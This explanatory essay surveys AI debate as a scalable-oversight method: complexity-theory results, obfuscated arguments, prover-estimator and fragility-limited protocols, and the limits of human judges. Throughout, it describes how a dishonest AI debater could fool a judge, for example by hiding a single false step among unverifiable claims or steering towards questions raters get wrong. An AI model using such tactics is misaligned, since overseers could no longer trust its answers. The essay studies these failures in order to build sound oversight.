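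A judge picking a half at random each time would have reached the number 15 only one time in sixteen, and with 2⁶⁴ numbers it would almost never find a single false one. In the list of a million numbers, too, a knowledgeable opponent could have pointed straight to the swapped pair.

Irving and colleagues make the same point about Go. A novice cannot tell whether an opening move is good, because that depends on every possible continuation. But the novice can watch two strong players play on from that move and count the score at the end. The result is evidence about the move, though not proof, because even strong players make mistakes.

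Debates also stay short when there are many alternatives, because an opponent chooses the line of argument. In amplification, a related training method, a person breaks a question into smaller questions that an AI system answers separately. Amplification needs a tree about 20 levels deep to find the best of a million destinations by comparing them in pairs, while a debate needs only two statements.

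Unlike in an interactive proof, soundness in a debate depends on how well Bob plays. If he had disputed the range from 1 to 8, where Alice's count was right, she could have answered truthfully from then on, and the judge would have accepted seven primes. Theorem 1 rules out such mistakes by assuming that both debaters play optimally, which no real system can do on problems this hard.

The judge must also be able to check the last claim in the debate. For example, a debate about whether a covered coin shows heads is useless if nobody may uncover the coin.

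Chance causes a subtler problem. Suppose each step of a simulation includes a coin toss, and Alice claims that 1,000 tosses in a row came up heads. Bob can't point to a false step, because heads is plausible at each one, although the whole run is almost impossible. The theorem still applies if the question fixes the results of the coin tosses in advance, because the simulation then has only one correct course. But Irving and colleagues doubted that practical AI systems could learn to debate in that form, especially about chaotic processes.

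Some questions take more statements to settle than the rules allow. A debater can then claim that the question can't be settled within the limit, and the opponent can contest this. In a game with a limit of 100 moves, Alice might say that the outcome won't be clear by then and try to prolong the game, while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he refutes her claim. Otherwise, her admission of ignorance stands. This guards against debaters who plead ignorance whenever a question is hard.

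### How little the judge has to read

The judge in the debate about primes read all of Alice's figures but had only one hard thing to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge needs to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict. The debaters have unlimited computing power and may write as much as they like.

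The main theorem is that the problems a debate can settle when the judge reads at most a constant times log n bits, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added advice string of polynomial length, which is the same for all questions of a given length. The advice is needed because the theorem limits only the number of bits the judge reads, so each question length may have a different judge, with no single program that produces them all.

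The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. In an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge, the judge's calculation can be written as a circuit of m gates, each computing one bit from two others. After the debate, Alice writes out the value of every gate, ending with a verdict in her favour, and Bob names one gate whose value he says doesn't follow from its two inputs. The new judge reads that gate's number, which takes log₂ m bits, and then its value and two inputs, which take three more. Bob wins if the gate is wrong, and otherwise Alice wins.

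If Alice won the original debate, she can write out the true calculation, and Bob will find no error in it. If Bob won, the true calculation ends in his favour, so Alice can reach the opposite verdict only by getting at least one gate wrong, and Bob points to one such gate. If she writes the true calculation instead, he points to its verdict. The judge can then decide the case by reading 23 bits instead of evaluating a million gates.

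For the converse, a judge that reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ − 1 places it could look, because each bit it reads can send it to one of two places next. If ℓ is a constant times log n, that number is polynomial in n. The debaters can drop every round the judge could never look at. A table of polynomial size, supplied as advice, can record where the judge looks and how it rules. A machine with polynomial memory can then find the winner in the usual way.

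The same counting gives a minimum number of bits the judge must read. A judge that reads 19 bits has at most 524,287 places to look, so if the correct answer depends on all of a question's million bits, some of them would never affect the verdict. The judge must therefore read at least 20. Letting the judge toss coins hardly helps. Even with an error rate of one in three, it must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the question.

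Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that checking the answer to a million-bit question takes "only around 20 queries", however hard the problem is. That is somewhat generous, because 20 is the minimum for such questions and the upper bound grows with the work the judge would otherwise have done. If the judge's own calculation would take n³ gates, the upper bound is 63 queries, which is still tiny. A proof that some problem in P requires log₂ n + 6 queries, only slightly above the minimum, would also show that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound the researchers could cite was about 5n.

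The result has a forerunner from the 1990s. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes a judge that can decide any problem in PSPACE by tossing a number of coins proportional to log n and reading a constant number of bits of the debate, provided the players write their moves in a special code. This doesn't conflict with the newer minimum, because the older model doesn't count the bits of the question that the judge reads. The older model also allows some chance of error, whereas the cross-examining judge never errs if the debaters play optimally.

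### Alternation and refereed games

The theorem behind AI debate was decades old in 2018. *Alternation*, published by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer in 1981, combined two 1976 conference papers about a new kind of theoretical machine. At some steps the machine branches and accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at other steps it accepts only if every branch does. The first kind of branching corresponds to Alice's turn in a debate and the second to Bob's. The paper compares the machine to a process that starts several others, waits for their reports and combines the answers.

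Chandra and colleagues proved that such a machine, running in polynomial time, can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. In one direction of the proof, the machine guesses a midpoint and checks both halves, and the other direction uses a walk through the tree of possible computations, as in the two arguments above. By 1998 Feigenbaum had described the model as two all-powerful players who "argue" before a polynomial-time referee. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to propose such a game for training AI systems.

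Feigenbaum also describes games against nature, Christos Papadimitriou's name for contests in which one player only tosses coins. Papadimitriou showed that these games too decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. An interactive proof with public coins is a game of this type that must also accept true claims with much higher probability than false ones. In effect, it is a debate in which Bob picks his challenges at random.

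A Bob who plays at random can catch lies only if the claim is first turned into polynomials, as in sum-check, but a Bob who plays to win doesn't need this step. The midpoint debate still works if M consults an oracle, because the last disputed step involves at most one query, which the judge can make. A proof with a single prover, by contrast, can fail with an oracle.

In a debate, everyone sees every statement. Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz studied refereed games, in which the judge instead exchanges private messages with each of two competing provers. Kol and Raz (2014) report in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* that Feige and Kilian (1997), in *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)*, showed that such games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with a single round, and exactly those in EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time,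 with polynomially many rounds.

The private messages make the difference, because in an open debate a machine can work backwards and find the best move in each position separately. When the judge withholds information, a player has to make the same move in all the positions that look alike to it, so this method no longer finds the winner. The midpoint debate also shows why open debate isn't known to decide everything in EXP. A computation that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially large memory, so Alice couldn't write down even one snapshot of it.

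Kol and Raz suggest that a customer could send the same calculation to two competing cloud-computing companies and have them dispute any difference in their answers. The customer would get the right answer with high probability as long as one company was reliable. This assumes that one company follows the protocol, whereas in AI debate, training has to make honest play the winning strategy.

### "Analogies only"

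Irving and colleagues described their arguments from complexity theory as "analogies only". They didn't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They argued that a weak judge need not limit the system. If debate works as it does in theory, the limits come from what the system can learn and how well developers can train it.

The theory limits how much its judges can compute but leaves out the possibility that they make mistakes. In the debate about primes, a judge that mistook 15 for a prime would have declared Alice the winner. Ten of the numbers from 1 to 16 aren't prime, so she could have chosen as her false prime whichever one the judge was most likely to get wrong.

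## Debaters with limited computing power

Theorem 1 assumes optimal play, so in the debate about primes Bob always knew which half of the range to dispute. A weaker Bob might know that Alice's total was wrong but not which half contained the mistake. He would then do no better than a judge who picked halves at random.

The same thing happens in ordinary arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, but one is wrong and neither debater can tell which. If Bob has to name the wrong step, he succeeds on average once in 100 debates. He would never succeed against a sound argument of the same length, so a judge would see almost the same results in both cases. The judge would need about 300 debates to tell the two arguments apart with 95% confidence, and reading all 100 steps would be quicker.

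### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report running into this problem, which Irving and others had raised in theory. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges chosen partly because they struggled with physics. Even after Barnes and Christiano revised the rules to deal with evasive and ambiguous debaters, a debater with a wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

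Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob knows from a fast test that it isn't. He argues that the test is reliable because a certain lemma is true and the lemma implies that the test works. Alice argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims look equally plausible.

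Bob knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false but not which one. If he could always tell which half to dispute, he would find the smaller factor after about a thousand choices, and no published method can feasibly find it. Alice can likewise say that Bob's proof contains a mistake she can't locate. The judge then has two arguments, each with an opponent who says it contains a mistake. If the judge checked them step by step, every step of Bob's argument would turn out to be correct, and so would nearly every step of Alice's.

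Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. They found no such difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were long and fragile too. An honest argument already contained around 30 claims when less than half of it had been spelled out. By then the two sides' probabilities for any one claim differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

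They also give a general recipe for building such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither side can settle, such as "the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is even", and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, because either A is false, or A is true and can't imply the false claim F.

She can defend each of the two claims in the same way. To defend A, she picks an unsettled statement B and makes two new claims, that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. Both are true if A is true, and exactly one is false if A is false. After ten rounds Alice has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody has reason to suspect any one more than the others. In everyday language she would choose statements relevant to the question, so that each claim sounds like something an honest debater would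 say.

The honest debater can't always get around this problem by giving a simpler argument. An expert's confidence often comes from experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, and an argument that a layperson could follow may be very different from the expert's own reasoning. So experts can be justifiably 90% sure of many things that they couldn't prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

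Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time work, debate can establish only claims in MA, not everything in PSPACE. MA is like NP, except that the verifier who checks the witness can toss coins. Barnes and Christiano expected to trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for a flaw, or so robust that it would fail only if many of its steps were wrong. Doubly-efficient debate requires short arguments, and the protocols that followed it require robust ones.

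### Doubly-efficient debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, which takes at most one question to a human rater. With a 100-step argument, Bob can check all 100 steps himself and always find the bad one. The rules also let each side question a copy of the other debater that hasn't seen the rest of the exchange, which makes a false story harder to keep consistent.

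If an argument takes T steps to check, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of questions to human raters stays constant. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because any argument for a false conclusion contains at least one wrong step and Bob can check every step. This covers all problems in P relative to the oracle that represents human judgment. It also covers all problems in NP relative to that oracle if Alice can find the witness, for example a plan with a justification of each part.

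Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a second protocol for human judgments that vary randomly. Alice goes through the computation one bit at a time and states the probability that the next bit is 1. Each debater then asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the bit is 1 if the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability. The result is truly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can bias it.

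Bob can stop at any bit and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then asks people the question many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's figure. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, excluding any with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes one study and says that a rater would see a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes this, Alice wins when about three quarters of the raters see a clear flaw.

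If Alice misstates each of a million probabilities by one part in a million, no sample of practical size will reveal any of the errors, but together they may change the answer. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each reply changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times δ.

Suppose a computation asks 100 questions, each certain to get a "yes", and outputs "yes" only if every reply is "yes". If the chance of a "yes" to each question drops to 99%, the chance that the computation outputs "yes" drops to 37%, so K has to be more than 63. If the computation instead picked one of the 100 questions at random and repeated the reply, its chance of outputting "yes" would drop by only one percentage point, so K can be just above 1.

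The number of human judgments grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a million steps. The constants in the published version are also far from practical, since settling one dispute would take about 20 million answers from raters even with K = 1. The honest side is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate and taking the majority result improves the odds.

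In both versions, the debaters must write out the whole human-readable argument, which may be impossibly long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post from the same research project, describes an AI system that has learned shortcuts from its training data. The system might solve a problem in 1,000 steps, none of which a person could judge. If each step took another 1,000 steps to explain, the full argument would have a million steps.

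If Alice expands only the step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million, but this makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Alice can make 1,000 claims that neither debater can check and get exactly one of them wrong, and Bob won't know which one to dispute.

As a partial remedy, the post suggests that Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which interval contains a factor of the result. If she claims to know and is wrong, he can prove it. This works only if Bob can make up a problem that has a known answer and looks like the real one. That is infeasible for some puzzles based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse.

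### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely they are to be true, individually and in combination, and no longer has to find the mistake. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and they continue until a person can judge what is left. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong.

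Bob can defeat the 100-step argument without knowing where its one hidden error is. He can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, which gives each step a 99% chance of being right and the whole argument no chance. If Alice picks any step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is right and loses 0.99 in the other case, so on average she gains nothing.

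Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading the code but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the programmer has written good tests, they can answer the reviewer's doubts. If the code has a bug that neither of them can find, the programmer has no evidence to answer those doubts with.

However, a dishonest Bob can say the same thing about a 100-step argument that is entirely correct. His estimate for the whole argument is then off by 1, but his estimate for each step is off by only 0.01, so Alice gains very little by disputing any one step. The protocol therefore multiplies the stakes at each level by a fixed factor, ρ (rho), so that later corrections count for more. It also limits how fragile an argument may be.

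An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error, the conclusion has at most a ρ times ε chance of error. This must hold however the errors are correlated. If all 100 steps of an argument have to be right, a 0.01 chance of error on each can make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 100. A conclusion that rests on a large majority of studies is much more stable. The first version of the paper used a different definition, based on conditional probabilities, and had an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

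If Alice has a stable breakdown and can answer every subclaim in it, she can get an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob by being honest, where d is the number of levels. If she is dishonest, there is always a Bob with moderately more computing power who can limit her average payoff to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit doesn't depend on stability. If every breakdown Alice can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, because it has no way to distinguish her argument from a false one.

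These results concern a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. When Alice commits first, she answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. But Bob's best reply depends on how Alice plays, so a Bob who beats one dishonest Alice may lose to another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training.

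Bob's extra computing power also grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims at each level, through a factor of 2³ᑫ. This factor is 64 for q = 2, about a billion for q = 10, and about 10⁸⁹ for q = 99. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can use it to build him and training has to find him some other way.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions. She may still benefit from giving a wrong answer to a particular question. That is acceptable for a training signal, but not for someone who needs to know whether a specific answer is right.

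### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, says which are true, and shows that her claim follows from them by a rule agreed in advance. Bob first checks whether the argument is too fragile. If it is, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. At the last level, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

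Suppose the claim is that a certain statistical method is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, are correct and support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 are, so she has lied about at least 17. The chance that a paper chosen at random from her 66 is one she lied about is therefore at least 17/66, or just over 1/4. Bob doesn't need to know anything about the papers beforehand.

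If Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one lie about those 50 would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking the paper she lied about. The protocol rejects such an argument as too fragile. With the limit set at 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 supporting papers, because with 65 Bob's chance of finding a lie could fall just below 1/4.

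Bob's test uses fractional block sensitivity, a measure from complexity theory that is equivalent to ρ-stability. To calculate it, he gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so any 17 of them weigh 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

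Bob then picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false subclaims would overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight of all subclaims is at most ρ, so he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. The weights are easy to find for a majority vote, but in general the number of sets Bob has to consider can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims.

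Now suppose that each judgment about a paper rests on 99 subclaims of its own, and each of those on another 99. With a limit of 4 at each level, a debate catches a false claim with probability of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability, and each one ends with a single human judgment. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. The savings depend heavily on the type of argument:

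| Agreed rule | Subclaims Alice says are true | Fewest lies needed to support a false conclusion | Chance that one check finds a lie | Average number of debates to catch a lie at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 | 1 in 99 | 970,299 |
| A majority must be true | 50 | 1 | 1 in 50 | 125,000 |
| A majority must be true | 66 | 17 | about 1 in 4 | about 59 |
| A majority must be true | 99 | 50 | about 1 in 2 | about 8 |

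Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best way to play whatever the other side does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins. An honest Bob uses the same sampling rule against every Alice, and with enough repetitions he almost certainly catches a false claim. The guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, because Bob no longer has to adapt to Alice's latest strategy.

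The number of repetitions grows as ρᵈ, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. Their proof considers a checker that combines the judge with an honest Bob, sees Alice's entire breakdown and can request any human judgments. If every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right at least two thirds of the time needs at least ρᵈ/3 judgments. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), the minimum is 22. If all 99 subclaims have to be true at each level, ρ is 99 and the minimum is 323,433.

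The reason is that the checker can't look at every answer. Whatever questions it tends to ask, changing some set of answers that it rarely looks at would overturn the conclusion. This argument assumes Bob can learn about the answers only by asking for judgments. Li and colleagues leave open whether a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice could do better. They note that the proof of IP = PSPACE avoids such limits by using the formula behind the claim, and doubt that anyone could do the same with human judgment.

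Robustness matters even without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They show that with a single prover, a verifier can check a computation that uses an oracle by sampling a few of the oracle's answers. This works if changing a small fraction of the answers would not change the result. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, for example, any 16 answers could change without affecting the majority.

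A single prover needs some such condition because, as Chen and colleagues report, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient method of this kind works for every computation with an oracle. Li and colleagues point out that this robustness condition is a special case of their limit on fragility. The two methods still suit different situations, because Chen and colleagues' method needs the whole computation laid out at the start, while in a debate Alice can break down her argument as she goes.

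### What the protocols leave out

The limit on fragility excludes many arguments that people care about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a contract is as fragile as possible, because every passage has to be right. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle the contract if Alice can justify every passage in steps that a person could judge and Bob has time to check them all. Mathematical proofs are just as fragile, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to Lean and using debate for the rest. Like Li and colleagues, they also defend the limit, arguing that if every step rests on imprecise human judgment, people should be suspicious of an argument that would fail if a single step were wrong.

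When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced their protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but said that it shouldn't change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had originally asked how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and rejecting all fragile arguments comes close to that. On this view, the new protocols have narrowed the problem but not solved it.

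She thought the problem might rarely come up in practice. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for many kinds of claim, or honest debaters may usually find a stable argument. She suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.

Independence is hard to guarantee, however. Suppose each of Alice's 66 papers has a 10% chance of containing a fault that no reader could see. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least 17 papers are faulty is about 1 in 5,000, so the majority is strong evidence. But if all 66 papers analyse the same data, and there is a 10% chance that the data are faulty, the chance that they are all wrong is 1 in 10.

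The stability condition doesn't protect against this. It allows for errors that occur together, but it assumes that a person who looks at a false subclaim will recognise it as false. Bob could send the judge to any of the papers, and each one would pass. He could object that the 66 papers are really one piece of evidence and shouldn't be counted separately, but only if he knew about the shared data and could convince the judge that it mattered. The judge may also be a source of shared error, because if raters all misread a certain kind of question in the same way, consulting more of them won't correct the verdict.

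## Human judgment in place of a formal judge

Every protocol for debaters with limited computing power ends by asking a person one small question, and its proof assumes that the person answers correctly. The issue does not arise in Theorem 1 because whoever sets up the debate can choose the judge. But human raters already have their own abilities and blind spots, and nobody can write down the function they compute.

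### A person as an oracle

A function that reproduces human judgment may well exist. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard model of a computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies the thesis to people. If human judgment and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, people could in principle follow the system's reasoning in steps they can judge, and the number of steps would grow only polynomially. But nobody has a program that computes human judgment, so the thesis doesn't help anyone design a judge.

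Theorists therefore treat the person as an oracle, H. They treat the reasoning that uses H's answers as a machine, M, and write M(H) for the result M reaches when H answers its queries. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, M is a set of instructions in ordinary language.

In the caffeine review, M searches the literature and drops any study with a clear methodological flaw. From the rest, it keeps only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and it combines their results with a specified statistical model. A computer could do much of this, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgment, so M queries H on that question for each study.

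In the model, the debaters can consult H too. In practice, they use what they learned in training to predict what a rater would say, and only the judge's questions go to actual people. An honest debater is therefore one that predicts the raters correctly. If raters would say that 15 is prime, "prime" is the honest answer in this model, and a debater that said otherwise would lose if the debate ended on that question.

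No rater takes part after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that people trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw, so any mistake the debaters have learned to expect from raters can carry over into the answers users receive.

### What a sound debate certifies

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* aims to give an AI system the training incentives it would have if people could answer an unlimited number of questions. A sound debate protocol meets this standard and its verdict is M(H), but that does not guarantee that M(H) is true.

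In the caffeine review, the honest debater could defend M(H) and win even though the conclusion about caffeine is false. This could happen if raters called a study flawed whenever its result surprised them, if M were a poor procedure (for instance, because six weeks is too short for the effect to show), or if journals rarely published trials that found no effect, which would skew the literature M searches.

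Irving describes debate as a faster way of evaluating a large computation. The slow way is to follow every branch, which takes exponentially more work, instead of letting the debaters choose which one to follow. To argue that debate is safe, one then has to show that the slow computation is safe, even with small perturbations, and that training for debate produces something close to it. The theorems about debate help only with the second part, and they don't complete it, because they concern optimal play and not training.

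So "M(H) is safe" is a separate and demanding assumption. When raters answer inconsistently, M has to query enough of them to average out the noise. When they are predictably wrong, M has to reach the answer through other questions that they answer correctly. For instance, if surprising results bias raters against a study, M could hide the results and ask only how the researchers assigned students to groups and how many dropped out.

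Irving gives the example of AI systems that do safety research, which many organisations plan to supervise with methods like debate, and writes that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". If raters share that optimism, M(H) may be wrong however well the debate protocol works.

### Why a black box favours two debaters

A proof relativizes if it still works when every party in it gets access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recounts how Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed two oracles in 1975, one relative to which P = NP and another relative to which P ≠ NP. A proof that relativizes would give the same result for both oracles, so no such proof can settle whether P = NP.

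The proof that IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, had already found an oracle relative to which interactive proofs fail for some claims that a single counterexample would refute. For example, suppose a cake recipe consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, giving about 10³⁰ recipes, and an oracle reports whether Maria would like any given one. A prover truthfully claims that she would like none of them. The verifier can question the prover at length but can ask the oracle about only a million recipes.

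With so many recipes, there must be one that the verifier has less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of asking about. If we change the oracle so that Maria likes only that recipe, the claim becomes false, but a prover who behaves as before will almost always lead the verifier through the same conversation, and the verifier will accept. So this verifier can't be both complete and sound. The full construction repeats this step with longer and longer recipes to rule out every possible verifier.

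With a second prover, the difficulty disappears, as it did with the lemon cake. If Maria likes any of the recipes, Bob names it.

Sipser and Fortnow then conjectured that some claims of this kind have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. The protocols of 1989 disproved this. Fortnow later attributed the difference between the oracle result and the 1989 result to the algebra in those protocols. He also showed that IP = PSPACE still holds relative to oracles with a suitable algebraic structure. The oracle result was therefore misleading for problems with an explicit formula, but it is more relevant to human judgment, for which nobody has a formula.

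This result shows that no single-prover method works for all oracles, but one could still work for human judgment, which is a particular oracle and may have structure that a protocol could use. Chen and colleagues' single-prover proofs cover computations that tolerate a few wrong answers, as well as oracles that are low-degree polynomials. Human judgment is not known to have this kind of polynomial structure.

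The proof for debate doesn't depend on what is inside the oracle, because the judge can ask it the last disputed question. But Fortnow points out that the theorem holds only if all the questions are short enough for the judge to ask. A machine with polynomial memory can run for exponential time, so if the space for writing questions doesn't count towards its memory, it can ask the oracle an exponentially long question. A polynomial-time judge couldn't ask that question, and the equivalence between debate and PSPACE would fail. For a human judge, this condition excludes any judgment that depends on taking in a whole legal code at once.

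The same pattern appears with claims whose witnesses may be exponentially long. Two cooperating provers can establish these claims, but the proof of this also uses polynomials and fails relative to some oracles. Competing debaters can establish them relative to any oracle if each can question copies of the other, as in Barnes and Christiano's rules.

This gives a technical reason to prefer two provers when the judge is a black box. That reason bears only on whether the debate will match M(H), not on whether M(H) is right.

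### Random and systematic error

Asking more people reduces random error. If each rater has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others, the majority of 21 raters is wrong about 2.6% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about once in 77,000 questions. But if a question misleads people, so that each rater, still independently, has only a 30% chance of being correct, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The majority of 101 is then right only about once in 77,000 questions.

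Training on human answers has a similar effect. Irving and colleagues note that a system trained to copy people can't do better than its training data, except by removing unsystematic errors. It still copies the mistakes that people share.

Competition makes systematic errors more dangerous, because a debater can steer the debate towards a question that raters reliably get wrong, whereas it can't count on a random slip. Irving and colleagues saw something like this in a small test where an image classifier judged debates about handwritten digits. When the classifier saw random parts of an image, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but the debaters' successful lies clustered on 8 and 9.

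### Belief bias and missing concepts

Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by their prior beliefs rather than its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. A debate follows a single line of argument, so Bob may not have room to establish them all.

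Suggested remedies for belief bias in judges include a majority vote, giving more weight to people who prove to be better judges, clearer instructions and practice. A vote helps only if most judges don't share the bias. Two psychological studies linked belief bias to time pressure, but a third found no link. It may be enough to know which questions people can't judge well. Skilled debaters would also learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase and does harm otherwise.

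Judges may also lack the concepts that an argument needs, though sometimes this doesn't matter. Suppose Bob argues that a certain mathematical object is unique because it is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. Alice accepts these premises but denies the conclusion. A judge who has never heard of either term can still see that the conclusion follows.

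The judge can do this because the terms behave like labels, unlike concepts that nobody has formalized. Irving and colleagues give the example of probability. If an argument depends on a method of weighing evidence that the judge doesn't know, the debater first has to convince the judge that the method is sound. They thought more advanced reasoning might depend on methods that no current human knows and that might be impossible to explain.

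A related problem arises when an answer depends on evidence from several sources, because a debate examines only one of them. If the conclusion is a simple total, Bob can dispute one of the figures that Alice added up. But if one piece of evidence changes how much another should count, it is unclear whether examining only one piece still gives the right answer.

The length of a debate might matter too. In theory, a judge who can understand only three consecutive statements at a time can still decide a debate of a hundred statements, as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. Irving and colleagues suspected that people would judge less well this way. They saw little harm in a judge admitting ignorance, but thought successful lies could be disastrous.

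### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving thinks a debate protocol could be designed to withstand some kinds of systematic error, so that less depends on M. One such design assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob marks a set of questions up to this size, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the rater's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions of that size.

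Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical method, raters agree with her about 66 of them, and no other questions count. If ε is 10%, Bob can overturn nine of these judgments, leaving 57, and Alice still wins. If ε is 20%, he can overturn 19, leaving 47, and she loses. The limits on fragility in the previous section protect against false subclaims that a person would recognise as false if asked, and Bob's right to overrule the judge protects against those a person would accept.

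The set of marked questions may be far too large to write down. The protocol could instead freeze a copy of Bob and ask it, one question at a time, whether to reject the rater's answer. The judge would check that the copy doesn't reject too many answers by testing it on random questions. But the copy would have to work out its whole strategy in advance, which may be very hard. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee would hold if the debaters had realistic limits on computing power.

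It also matters which questions ε is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of the questions people normally answer, they may well be right 99% of the time, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet. With a million normal questions, Bob could mark 10,000 of them. Those might include every question relevant to the debate, in which case Alice could never win. If ε is instead a fraction of the questions that come up in debates, Bob's power is suitably limited, but there is much less reason to think that people answer 99% of those questions correctly.

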